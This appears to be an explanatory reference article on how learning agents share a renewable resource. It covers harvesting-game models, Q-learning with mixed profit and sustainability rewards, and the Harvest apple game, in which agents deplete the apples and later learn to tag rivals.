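# Sustainable cooperation among learning agents that share a renewable resource

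## What is a common-pool resource, and why do self-interested users exhaust it?

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is lost to the others. Fish stocks, groundwater basins and grazing land are the usual examples. If the resource renews itself, its users could live off the new growth indefinitely. Yet each user gains by taking a little more, and if they all do so, the resource may collapse. Economists and biologists have built mathematical models of this problem since the 1950s. More recently, computer scientists have replaced the users with learning agents, which are programs that repeatedly decide how much to take from a simulated stock and adjust their behaviour to the results. A model in which several agents repeatedly harvest a shared stock that regrows is called a harvesting game. Researchers use these games to find out when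 agents come to limit their harvest, and they disagree about how to bring this about. Some build concern for the resource or for the other users into the agents' aims. Others think this is unrealistic, because nobody can rewrite the aims of a real fishing fleet, and look for methods that leave the agents' aims unchanged.

### Stock, flow and growth

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom defined a common-pool resource as a natural or man-made system large enough that keeping people out of it is costly, though not impossible (*An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, 1990, a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*). Her examples include fishing grounds, bridges and mainframe computers. Unlike a public good such as a weather forecast, which many people can use without diminishing it, a common-pool resource has less left for others when one person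 uses it. For example, a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others.

Ostrom also distinguished a resource's stock from its flow. The stock is the amount of the resource that exists, such as the fish in a bay, and the flow is the new growth that the stock yields per period. Users can keep harvesting indefinitely if on average they take no more than the flow. Taking more shrinks the stock and, because the flow depends on the stock, also reduces what they can take later.

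The standard formula for that dependence is logistic growth:

G(N) = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the stock and G(N) is its growth in one period. K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock that the environment can support, and r is the growth rate when the stock is too small for crowding to matter. If r = 0.5 and K = 1000, a stock of 200 grows by 0.5 × 200 × (1 − 200/1000) = 80. Growth peaks at half the carrying capacity, where a stock of 500 grows by 125. A stock of 900 grows by only 45. Growth is low in a small stock because few fish are breeding, and low in a crowded one because there is little food to support more fish.

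Because of this hump, a steady catch is weak evidence that a fishery is safe. A catch of 80 per year exactly matches growth at a stock of 200 and also at a stock of 800. If a bad year pushes the stock from 800 down to 790, growth rises to about 83 and the stock recovers. The same drop from 200 to 190 reduces growth to about 77, so if the fishers keep taking 80, the stock and its growth both shrink every year until no fish are left.

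### How much to take

The maximum sustainable yield is the largest catch that a stock can support period after period. In the example, it is 125, at a stock of 500. This biological benchmark ignores the cost of fishing. Economists add costs with the Gordon–Schaefer model, which *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) presents as the theoretical foundation of the field. In this model, the catch is proportional to fishing effort and to the stock, so a boat catches half as much when fish are half as plentiful.

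Suppose that each boat catches 1% of the stock per period, that a fish sells for 1, and that a boat costs 2 per period to run. With E boats the stock settles where growth equals catch, which works out at 1000(1 − 0.02E). Some fleet sizes stand out:

| | Boats | Stock | Catch | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum economic yield | 20 | 600 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 25 | 500 | 125 | 50 | 75 |
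| Open access | 40 | 200 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The maximum economic yield is the catch at which total profit is greatest. It takes fewer boats than the maximum sustainable yield, so a sole owner who cared only about long-run profit would leave more fish in the water than a manager who wanted the largest sustainable catch.

Under open access, anyone may fish, so new boats keep arriving until revenue falls to the level of cost and no profit remains. The Canadian economist Scott Gordon worked this out in 1953 and 1954. In his account, a fisher deciding whether to enter looks at the average catch per boat and ignores how much the extra boat adds to the total catch. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) retraced his reasoning from his papers and letters in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, and found that the biologist Milner Schaefer, not Gordon, put most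 of the biology into the model three years later.

In the example above, 20 boats each catch 6 and make a profit of 4. A 21st boat brings the stock down to 580, catches 5.8 and earns its owner 3.8, so the owner has a reason to add it. But the total catch rises by only 1.8, less than the 2 that the boat costs to run. The other 20 boats each lose 0.2, or 4 in total, which is more than the newcomer's profit.

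"Exhaust" can mean wiping out the profit or wiping out the fish. Open access in this example eliminates the profit but leaves a fifth of the original fish. How many remain depends on prices and costs. If the cost of running a boat falls from 2 to 0.5, the stock settles at 50 instead of 200, and Li and colleagues note that negligible costs or very high prices can cause outright collapse. They also describe how a fishery can collapse without being shared. If money invested elsewhere grows faster than the fish do, a sole owner may do best to catch everything and invest the proceeds.

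### A game for two harvesters

The best-known account of the problem is Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which uses the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore adds animals, and Hardin concluded that this ruins the pasture for everyone.

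A small game makes the argument exact. Two users choose harvests x1 and x2, and each earns

own harvest × (12 − x1 − x2).

The bracket is the value of each unit taken. It falls as the total harvest rises, for instance because fish become harder to find.

If the other user takes x2, a selfish user does best by taking (12 − x2)/2. Both users do this only when each takes 4 and earns 4 × 4 = 16. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If the two instead maximised their joint earnings, they would take 6 in total. Split equally, that is 3 each, and each would earn 3 × 6 = 18.

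Now let one of them break ranks and take 4 while the other stays at 3. The value of a unit drops from 6 to 5. The deviator gains 5 on the extra unit, loses 1 on each of the other three, and ends up with 20. The other user is left with 15. Restricted to harvests of 3 and 4, a user's own earnings look like this:

| | The other takes 3 | The other takes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Take 3 | 18 | 15 |
| Take 4 | 20 | 16 |

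Taking 4 pays better whatever the other user does, and yet both would be better off if both took 3. A situation with this structure is a social dilemma. With two players and two choices it is the familiar prisoner's dilemma. (A deviator free to pick any amount would take 4.5 and earn 20.25, but the smaller table loses little.)

Two selfish users waste little, earning 32 together when they could have earned 36. Larger groups do far worse under the same rule. With five selfish users, each takes 2 and the group earns 20. With eleven, each takes 1 and the group earns 11. Li and colleagues attribute this to each user bearing only 1/N of the damage in a group of N.

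### Repetition, and what Ostrom found

This game leaves out regrowth. The 12 stays the same however much the users took last season, while in a fishery heavy harvests would reduce it. The game is also played only once. If the same two users meet every season, each can make restraint depend on what the other did before. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can then sustain cooperation as an equilibrium. For example, each can follow a strategy called grim trigger, taking 3 until the other takes 4 and then taking 4 forever. Taking 4 first raises a player's income by 2 once and lowers it by 2 in every later season, so a player no longer benefits from it if they value next season's income at least half as much as this season's.

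The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee that users will reach it, since both users taking 4 forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Li and colleagues point out that grim trigger is also brittle, because a poor season caused by the weather can look like cheating and set off permanent retaliation. Ostrom and her collaborators examined hundreds of case studies of shared resources and found no group of harvesters that used grim trigger.

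Field studies found many groups that avoided the collapse. Hardin had seen private property and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines, as the two ways out. The studies pointed to a wider range of arrangements, many of which the users had devised themselves. In one set of cases, 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. Long-lived arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started low and rose for repeat offenders. In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin later limited his claim of ruin to an "unmanaged commons".

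I don't think this refutes Hardin's mechanism. In laboratory versions of the problem, people who could not talk to one another and did not know who they were playing with took even more than the Nash equilibrium amount, and they did much better once they could talk face to face. The pessimistic prediction seems to hold roughly where its assumptions hold. Learning agents in the simplest harvesting games are in much the same position as the participants who could not talk, because they cannot make promises or draw up rules.

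### Agents that learn

Ostrom thought that people who depend on a resource they only partly understand must learn largely by trial and error. The game-theoretic calculations above skip this step and go straight to the equilibrium. To study the learning itself, with a stock that regrows, researchers use a Markov game: a game played over many steps in which the joint actions change a shared state and each agent receives its own reward. In a fishery the state is the stock, the actions are the harvests, and the rule that links one step to the next is

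next stock = stock + growth − total harvest.

If the logistic stock from earlier starts at 500 and two agents each take 100 per step, the stock falls to 425, 347, 261, 157 and then 23. In the sixth step only about 34 fish remain to be caught, which brings the pair's total catch to about 1,034. If they had each taken 62.5 per step, the stock would have stayed at 500, and their total catch would have passed 1,034 in the ninth step and kept rising.

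Whether an agent prefers the slower path depends on its discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies rewards for every step of delay. The agent tries to maximise

r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + …

where r0 is the reward now, r1 the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a fish ten steps away counts for 0.90 of a fish today; with γ = 0.9 it counts for 0.35. Among people, Ostrom observed, patience varies with circumstances. Villagers who hope that their grandchildren will fish the same bay look far ahead, while a trawler crew can move on when the bay is empty. In a learning agent γ is a setting that the designer picks.

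Reinforcement learning is the general name for methods by which an agent improves its behaviour through trial and error, guided by rewards. Q-learning is one of the simplest. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new one:

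new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimate of an action's value. For example, an agent might estimate that taking 100 fish from a stock of 500 is worth 600. It takes them, gets a reward of 100, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 500. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the new experience gives a value of 100 + 0.9 × 500 = 550, and with α = 0.1 the estimate drops from 600 to 595. Over many thousands of such updates, the estimates for harvests that deplete the stock come to reflect the smaller rewards that follow. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries one at random so that it does not settle too early on a poor strategy.

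Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used a version of this method in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Their agents gather apples on a two-dimensional map. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it, and apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby. An agent alone on a map learned to harvest efficiently and leave enough apples for regrowth. This indicates that the method can handle a delayed loss, at least when the agent that holds back also gets the benefit.

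An independent learner learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Q-learning assumes that this environment follows fixed rules, so that the same action in the same state leads to the same distribution of results. That assumption fails when the other agents are also learning. Suppose an agent takes 60 from a stock of 500 while its neighbour also takes 60, and the stock rises to 505. If the neighbour later learns to take 100, the same action in the same state brings the stock down to 465, and the agent's earlier estimate is no longer correct. Mathematical guarantees that hold for a single Q-learner therefore do not carry over. Perolat and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to describe what such agents end up doing, not to prescribe an ideal learning rule.

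### Material payoff and training reward

So far "earnings" and "reward" have meant nearly the same thing, but for learning agents they can differ. The material payoff is what an agent or its owner actually gains, such as fish caught minus costs. The training reward is the number that the learning algorithm maximises. In the apple game the two coincide because an agent's reward is its own harvest, but a designer can add a term for the health of the stock or for the other agents' income. For example, *Sustainability is possible despite greed* (von der Osten, Kirley and Miller, 2017) models agents that trade off profit against ecological sustainability. An extra term changes what the agent learns to do but does not itself add to its owner's catch.

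People's norms resemble an agent's training reward. Ostrom described norms as values that people attach to actions themselves, apart from their immediate consequences, so that someone who has taken a promise to heart feels shame at breaking it. A fisher with a norm of restraint may hold back even though the norm doesn't change what the catch would sell for. The parallel is loose because fishers develop their norms by living among other people, whereas an agent's training reward is chosen by its principal, the person, firm or state it acts for.

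The two-user game shows why a principal might hesitate to train its agent to maximise the two users' combined earnings. If both principals do this, each agent takes 3, because a total of 36 is better than 35, and each principal earns 18. If only one does, the other agent maximises its own earnings and takes 4. The modified agent still takes 3, because a total of 35 is better than 32. It does well on its training objective, but its principal earns 15 instead of the 16 an ordinary selfish agent would have earned, while the rival earns 20 instead of 16. If the agents can choose any harvest, the result is even more unequal. In the only equilibrium, the modified agent takes nothing and the selfish agent takes 6, so the selfish agent's principal receives all of the maximum possible joint total of 36.

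## How is a game with both profit and sustainability goals modelled, and what do its agents learn?

A principal who wants both income and a lasting stock can train an agent on both goals, usually through a mixed reward, which is a weighted sum of personal profit and a measure of the resource's health. Von der Osten and colleagues trained agents on such a reward and found that a group could sustain the stock even with most of the weight on profit. Working through their game by hand shows that the agents were less selfish than the paper's title suggests.

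### The harvesting game

The stock grows as in the earlier logistic example, with the same growth rate of 0.5 and carrying capacity of 1,000. Instead of choosing a catch directly, each agent i chooses an effort xi, which might stand for hours at sea. The efforts add up to X, and the group's harvest from a stock N is

H = β × X^α × N^(1 − α)

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas production function and normally use it to relate a firm's output to its labour and capital. Here effort replaces labour and the stock replaces capital. The constant β scales the harvest, and α sets how much effort matters compared with the stock. Doubling both effort and stock doubles the harvest, but with the paper's values of α = 0.35 and β = 0.4, doubling effort alone raises it by only about 27%.

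This makes small stocks more fragile than they are in the Gordon–Schaefer model, where a fixed fleet takes a fixed share of the fish. Here the share rises as the stock shrinks. A total effort of 100 takes 23% of a stock of 500, 40% of a stock of 100 and 51% of a stock of 50. A stock of 50 grows by only 47.5%, less than the catch, so it shrinks. The rules also keep total effort between 100 and 500, so the agents can never stop fishing. Once the stock falls below about 64, even the minimum effort will eventually wipe it out.

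The agents divide the harvest in proportion to effort, and every unit of effort costs c. Agent i's material payoff is therefore

πi = (xi / X) × H − c × xi

with c = 0.5 in the standard setting. An agent that supplies a tenth of the effort gets a tenth of the fish and pays for its own effort.

Before choosing, each agent can observe the stock, its own effort and payoff, and the group's total effort and payoff, but not what any other individual did or earned. It has to learn from experience because it knows neither the formulas nor what the others are about to do. An agent that knew both could predict the next stock exactly, because the formulas contain no random term.

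### Two signals and a weight

After each round an agent receives two signals. The profit signal ξ is +1 if the agent made a profit, 0 if it broke even and −1 if it made a loss. The stock signal λ is +1 if the stock grew, 0 if it stayed the same and −1 if it shrank. The training reward combines them:

R = wξ + (1 − w)λ

The weight w ranges from 0, where only the stock counts, to 1, where only profit does. Von der Osten and colleagues present the stock signal as the kind of social norm Ostrom described, which people may follow because they care about the environment or see that restraint helps the group. They used signs instead of amounts because the stock can change by hundreds in a round, while each of ten agents gains or loses only a few units, so the stock would far outweigh the profit in a plain sum.

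Take a stock of 500, which grows by 125, and three levels of total effort:

| Total effort | Harvest | Cost | Total profit | Change in stock | ξ | λ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 114 | 50 | 64 | +11 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 200 | 145 | 100 | 45 | −20 | +1 | −1 | 2w − 1 |
| 500 | 200 | 250 | −50 | −75 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The weight affects only the middle row. With w = 0.5, profitable overfishing earns a reward of 0, halfway between the other two rewards. With w = 0.9, it earns 0.8, almost as much as sustainable fishing.

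The boundaries between these outcomes follow from the formulas. Harvesting is profitable as long as

X < (β/c)^(1/(1 − α)) × N

which for the standard values is X < 0.709N. The stock grows as long as

X < (r(1 − N/K)/β)^(1/α) × N

where r is the growth rate and K the carrying capacity. At a stock of 500 these limits are about 355 for profit and 131 for sustainability. At small stocks the order reverses, and a fourth outcome appears. A stock of 120 grows by 53, and a total effort of 100 harvests only 45 of that, but the catch doesn't cover the cost of 50. The agents lose money while the stock recovers, and R is 1 − 2w.

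In the paper's equation, w is the weight on profit, but the text reverses this, describing w = 0 as pure profit-seeking and w = 1 as pure concern for the stock. One figure may follow the text, because its caption calls low weights "surprisingly sustainable", which would be surprising only if low weights meant more profit-seeking. From here on, w is the weight on profit.

The other slip is in the caption to the paper's first figure, which swaps α and β, giving α = 0.4 and β = 0.35. With those values, an effort of 200 would harvest only 121 from a stock of 500 and would count as sustainable. The table of parameters, which gives α = 0.35 and β = 0.4, is probably right. Von der Osten and colleagues report that only 7% of the possible choices are both profitable and sustainable. Measured as an area on a graph of stock against total effort, that share is about 6% with the table's values and 9%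 with the caption's. Farahbakhsh (2021) also used the table's values when rebuilding the model in *Modeling human-coupled common pool resource systems with techniques in evolutionary game theory*.

### What happened in the simulations

The agents learned independently using Q-learning. Each started with assets of 1,000 and added its profits and losses to them. Von der Osten and colleagues ran each simulation for 5,000 rounds and repeated every setting 50 times. In the first experiment, they gave profit and the stock equal weight and varied the group size from 1 to 15 agents. In the second, they kept ten agents and varied both the cost and the weight from 0.1 to 0.9.

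In the first experiment, the groups kept the stock fairly steady after a learning phase, and the agents' assets grew in the smaller groups. The stock oscillated around what the paper defines as the optimal level, where the widest range of total efforts is both profitable and sustainable, so a mistake by one agent does the least harm.

That definition concerns safety and has little to do with income. With the table's values, the widest range occurs at a stock of about 291, where any total effort between 100 and 206 is acceptable. But the stock only stays at 291 if total effort is about 206, and at that effort the harvest just covers its cost, which is Gordon's open-access outcome again. If the agents held their total effort at 100, the stock would settle at about 563 and they would together earn 73 per round. The smaller groups did make money, so they must have stayed on the profitable side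 of the "optimum", but being close to it doesn't show that they had found the most rewarding way to fish.

The claim in the paper's title comes from the second experiment, in which agents could put a large weight on profit without destroying the stock, unless the cost of harvesting was low. Von der Osten and colleagues add that agents driven by profit alone depleted the resource and eventually failed to make a profit. The highest weight they list is 0.9, so this claim concerns a case just beyond the range they describe. It agrees with a separate fish-pond model, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Modeling, Validation and Policy Simulation*, in which purely economic rewards quickly led to collapse and penalties for unsustainable fishing kept the stock low but stable.

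Cost had a large effect. Here is the group's total profit from a stock of 500 under three different costs:

| Total effort | Change in stock | Profit at c = 0.2 | Profit at c = 0.5 | Profit at c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +11 | 94 | 64 | 34 |
| 200 | −20 | 105 | 45 | −15 |
| 500 | −75 | 100 | −50 | −200 |

When effort is cheap, all three choices are profitable, including the one that removes 75 more fish than grow back. Only the sustainable choice is profitable when effort is expensive. In the simulations, low costs led to depleted stocks, while high costs preserved the stock but made the agents lose money. As harvesting costs rose, the agents had to put less weight on sustainability.

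As the number of agents rose towards 15, they could no longer make a profit. Von der Osten and colleagues attribute this to what they call reduced self-efficacy, meaning that in a large group an agent's own choice has too little influence on the outcome for the agent to learn which choices are good. They left the problem to later research.

### Every agent gets the same reward

The agents may not be a partly selfish group that learns to restrain itself, although they look like one. This reading of the equations rests on the derivation below, which is this reference's own analysis and does not appear in the paper.

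Agent i's payoff can be rewritten as

πi = xi × (H/X − c)

The bracket is the profit per unit of effort. It is the same for every agent because it contains only the total harvest, the total effort and the cost. Every agent's effort is positive, since no agent can drop out under the rules, so πi has the same sign as the bracket. In any round, therefore, the agents all make a profit, all break even or all make a loss. The stock signal is also the same for all of them, so if they all have the same w, they receive the same training reward in every round.

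Suppose ten agents share a stock of 500 and each makes an effort of 10, the least it is allowed. One of them then raises its effort to 50, the most it is allowed:

| | Profit of that agent | Profit of each other agent | Change in stock | R for all ten, at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 10 | 6.4 | 6.4 | +11 | 1 |
| One at 50 | 20.7 | 4.1 | −3 | 0 |

An agent that defects still catches more fish and more than triples its profit at the others' expense, but its training reward drops from 1 to 0, along with everyone else's. The profit signal depends only on whether the agent made money, not on how much, so it gives the agent no reason to want a larger share. In effect, the ten agents are trained as a team with a single goal.

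This holds for every weight, including w = 1. In training, no agent gains at the expense of the others, so such gains cannot be the cause if agents trained only on the profit signal destroy the stock. A single agent that controlled all the effort would receive the same rewards and could make the same mistake.

The two goals do not conflict within a round, so the weight does not settle a trade-off between them there. More total effort lowers both the profit per unit of effort and the growth of the stock. At any stock, then, cutting total effort can never turn a profit into a loss or growth into decline, so it never worsens either signal. But the two signals change at different points. At a stock of 500, the profit signal is +1 for every total effort from 100 to 355, so it does not discourage the overfishing between 131 and 355. Below a stock of 141, it is −1 whatever the agents do. The stock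 could still recover there if they made the minimum effort, but an agent trained only on profit gets no immediate reward for doing so. It would have to learn from the profits that return several rounds later.

Even a small weight on the stock signal creates a difference in reward between choices that have the same profit signal. With w = 0.9 and a stock of 120, the reward is −0.8 if the stock recovers and −1 if it doesn't. This may be why a small weight on sustainability was enough. The size of the weight still matters, because learners can miss small differences in reward while everyone is experimenting. Agents that choose their efforts at random average a total effort of 300, and no stock in this game can withstand a constant total effort of more than about 208.

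When harvesting is cheap enough that every available effort is profitable, the profit signal is always +1. It adds the same amount to the reward of every choice, so it gives agents no information about which effort to choose. This explains depletion at low cost better than von der Osten and colleagues' account, in which the profit part of the reward becomes dominant and steers agents towards greed. As costs rise, overfishing starts to lose money, and agents begin to learn restraint from the profit signal itself.

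The simulations still show that Q-learners can find a workable level of fishing from two very crude signals. They are much weaker evidence that selfish agents can do so, because the mixed reward openly added a concern for the stock to the agents' aims and, less visibly, removed any advantage from taking more than one's neighbour.

### Why a shared goal is still hard to learn

Agents with identical rewards can still fail, because each has to learn from a result that all of them produced. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

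A lone agent in this game can set the total effort anywhere from 100 to 500. With a stock of 500, it can try 100, 200 and 500 and see all three outcomes in the table. In a group of ten, suppose the other nine agents are still experimenting and average 30 each, for a combined effort of 270. The total is then 280 if the remaining agent chooses 10, and 320 if it chooses 50. Both totals are profitable and shrink the stock, so the reward is the same and the agent learns nothing from that round about whether it should have held back.

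This is also a coordination problem, because restraint is rewarded only if the other agents are already restrained. At a stock of 500, the stock grows only if total effort stays under 131. If one agent chooses its minimum of 10, the other nine must average less than about 13.4 each, which is not far above their own minimum. Otherwise, an agent that tries restraint gets no better reward than one that doesn't, at least in that round. All ten would do well if they all chose their minimum, but because they learn independently, they have to happen to try it at about the same time.

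*The Minds of Many*, by Von der Osten, Kirley and Miller, is another 2017 paper that uses the same game. Each of n agents can choose an effort between 100/n and 500/n, so fifteen agents together can put no more pressure on the stock than one agent can. If larger groups lose money under these rules, extra fishing capacity cannot be the reason. However, each agent has less influence in a larger group, because its range of effort falls from 400 units when it is alone to 40 in a group of ten and about 27 in a group of fifteen. This supports the self-efficacy explanation.

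As a remedy, von der Osten and colleagues, in the same paper, gave agents a simple "theory of mind", a model that predicts the others' actions from their past behaviour. More sophisticated agents also modelled what the others expected. Groups of five agents that knew the payoff formula maintained the stock and made a profit. In groups of ten, agents sorted one another into types to keep the calculation manageable. Every kind of group of this size maintained the stock, but only the more sophisticated agents that knew the payoffs increased their assets. Profit became almost impossible when some members of the group acted at random.

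The reward in that study instead gave equal weight to the stock level and the amount of the agent's payoff. An agent that took a larger share therefore received a larger reward, which brought back the conflict that the signs had removed. Although both papers describe the same fishery, the agents in this one compete rather than share a single goal.

### Deep reinforcement learning in the same kind of fishery

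Ordinary Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, so the designer has to divide stock and effort into a limited number of levels. *The Minds of Many* used five levels of stock and ten of effort. The steps between levels can be awkwardly large. If ten agents each choose among ten equally spaced efforts from 10 to 50, one step is about 4.4. When all ten move up one step from the minimum, total effort rises from 100 to 144, well above the sustainable limit of 131 at a stock of 500.

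Zhu and Kirley (2019), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in a Common-Pool Resource System*, tried two methods that replace the table with neural networks. The first was a deep Q-network, which Perolat and colleagues also used in their apple game. It can handle finely graded observations, but the agent still chooses from a fixed list of efforts. Zhu and Kirley report "significant shortcomings" with this method.

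They then switched to deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, which can output any effort within a range. One network, the actor, proposes an effort, and another, the critic, estimates the long-run reward of making that effort in the current situation. Training adjusts the critic so that its estimates match the rewards that follow, and the actor so that its proposals get higher estimates. The agent adds random noise to its choices to keep exploring. With DDPG the agents did significantly better on both the sustainability and the economic goals. The first method's coarse steps may partly explain why it did worse, but the two methods also learn in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

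Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski describe Zhu and Kirley's reward as a weighted combination of personal wealth and a measure of whether the resource is being depleted, and they consider such rewards unrealistic for real harvesters. Whether Zhu and Kirley's agents were competing depends on how the reward measured wealth. If it used only the sign of each agent's profit, and harvests were divided as in the 2017 game, the agents shared one reward and the argument above applies to them too. If it used the amount of profit, an agent could gain by taking a larger share, and the agents' success would be better evidence that learners can overcome a conflict of interest.

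Farahbakhsh extended the model, using 24 DDPG agents on a social network and dropping the stock signal. Each agent's reward combined a profit term, which rose with the agent's effort while harvesting was profitable, and a term for matching its neighbours' average effort. Agents could also reduce their effort to zero and stop fishing when it was unprofitable.

The cost of harvesting again made a large difference. At low costs the agents learned to fish hard and often ran the stock down, while higher costs generally left more fish. Between a cost of 0.6 and 0.7, the system went from profit to loss. Above that range, agents kept fishing at a loss although they were free to stop. Farahbakhsh suggests that matching the neighbours had become the easier way to earn reward, so the agents no longer responded to the state of the resource.

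In the profitable range, the agents fished less than the amount that Farahbakhsh had calculated as optimal, and the stock was higher than expected. Fishing less was sensible, because total profit at that optimum is zero, as in the 2017 model. Farahbakhsh calculated the optimum as the point where the limits for profit and sustainability meet, though the thesis describes it as the highest collective payoff that doesn't deplete the stock. With a cost of 0.5 and the thesis's other settings, that point is a total effort of about 322, while an effort of about 65 would bring in roughly 93 per round.

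Farahbakhsh concludes that self-interested agents learned to harvest sustainably in most settings without direct feedback for overharvesting. However, training did include some such feedback, since every agent received a penalty of −10 if the fish stock ran out before the end of a training run, while ordinary rewards lay between −1 and 1. Farahbakhsh also raised the stock's growth rate from 0.5 to 0.65 because the original value led to repeated depletion in most settings, and had the trained agents update their behaviour less often during testing because this made the system much more sustainable. Farahbakhsh presents these results as preliminary. They suggest that success in this family of models depends a good deal on how fast the fish grow back and how the agents are trained.

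## What do agents learn when they are rewarded only for their own harvest?

The training reward for most of the agents in those fisheries depended on something besides profit, such as the state of the stock or the behaviour of their neighbours. Perolat and colleagues rewarded their agents only for the apples they ate. Groups of twelve first learned to eat every apple on the map. Later the apples recovered, but mainly because the agents had learned to knock one another out of the game.

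### The commons game

The game, which researchers now usually call Harvest, takes place on a grid with walls and clusters of apple sites. At each step an agent can move one square in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. It sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, and there are no other rewards or penalties. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the map resets.

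The beam removes any agent in its path for 25 steps. The target can't eat during that time, and the shooter loses the time it spent chasing and aiming. Perolat and colleagues adapted the game from laboratory experiments in which people could pay to fine one another. They consider the beam more realistic than a fine because it changes what happens in the game and not only the scores. In the reviews NIPS (2017) published, one referee saw no reason to call it more realistic and thought it modelled a different incentive. The choice between a beam and a fine still matters for the apples, because an agent can keep eating after it is fined but not while it is removed.

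An eaten apple can regrow on the same site. The chance that it does so in a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

In a plus-shaped patch of five sites with no other apples nearby, each site is within two squares of the other four, so every empty site has the same chance of regrowth. The last column below gives the value, discounted at the agents' γ of 0.99, of eating each new apple as soon as it appears, which keeps the number left in the patch constant.

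| Apples left | Empty sites | Chance per site | New apples per step | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Growth is highest when the patch is a little over half full, much as in the logistic model. An empty patch stays empty until the episode ends. An agent with the patch to itself does best to keep three apples in it. An agent that eats the last apple gains a reward of 1 but gives up growth worth 4.

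If twelve agents share the new growth equally, the agent that eats the last apple still gains 1, but its share of the loss is only 0.33. The other eleven lose 3.6 between them. The incentive to overharvest begins before the last apple. Cutting the patch from three apples to two destroys growth worth 6.9, but the eater's share of that loss is 0.58, which is less than the 1 it gains.

Assuming an equal share is also optimistic, since an agent can't stop a rival from eating the apple it spared. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that this gives every agent a reason to eat the last apple before another does.

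The losses can be large even in a two-agent version of the game. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that each agent gets about 0.3 apples per step if both wait for regrowth and leave each other alone, but about 0.06 if both strip the map and use the beam.

### Four measures of how a group is doing

The income of a single agent is a poor guide to the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues defined four group measures. For N agents in an episode of T steps, with Ri the total reward of agent i, they are:

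- efficiency: U = (R1 + R2 + … + RN) / T
- equality: E = 1 − (sum of |Ri − Rj| over every i and j) / (2N × sum of all Ri)
- sustainability: S = (t1 + t2 + … + tN) / N, where ti is the average step at which agent i receives a reward
- peace: P = (NT − steps that agents spend in time-out) / T

Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group eats per step. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents eat the same number of apples and 1/N if one agent eats them all, where N is the number of agents. Peace is the average number of agents in play, so with twelve agents it is at most 12. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) also divides peace by N to get a share between 0 and 1.

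The sustainability measure has a misleading name, because it measures when the agents eat, not how many apples are left. A group that eats at an even rate for 1,000 steps scores about 500, and a group that finishes every apple within 100 steps scores about 50. A group that waited until step 900 and then ate every apple would score about 950, even though none would be left. A group living off two or three surviving patches could score 500, the same as a group in a full orchard. A high score is therefore a good sign only if efficiency is also high.

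### Plenty, collapse and recovery

The agent that learned restraint was alone on a small map, where a player moving at random sometimes ate every apple. The main experiment put twelve agents on a larger open map, where several agents together could easily eat every apple but one alone could not.

For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents began by moving at random and eating whatever they stepped on. They gradually learned to head for the densest patches, and they stopped using the beam because they found no benefit in it. Efficiency in this period was close to its peak for the whole of training. Perolat and colleagues call this phase "naïvety".

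Then the agents became so good at finding apples that, from about episode 900, they ate them faster than the apples could regrow. At the worst point, the map was bare about halfway through each episode, and the group ate less than half as many apples per episode as it had when everyone moved at random, leaving every agent worse off.

Efficiency and sustainability began to recover at about episode 1,500. When apples were very scarce, agents learned to tag a rival and eat the apples it would have taken. Later they also tagged one another when apples were less scarce, and peace fell steadily as efficiency and sustainability rose. Efficiency eventually slightly exceeded its original level.

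Agents in time-out don't eat, so tagging reduces the number of harvesters. This is similar to shrinking the fleet in the first section's fishing example, except that nobody sets the limit and the agents have to keep enforcing it. One hit removes an agent for 2.5% of an episode. To keep three of the twelve out of play on average, the agents would have to make 120 hits per episode.

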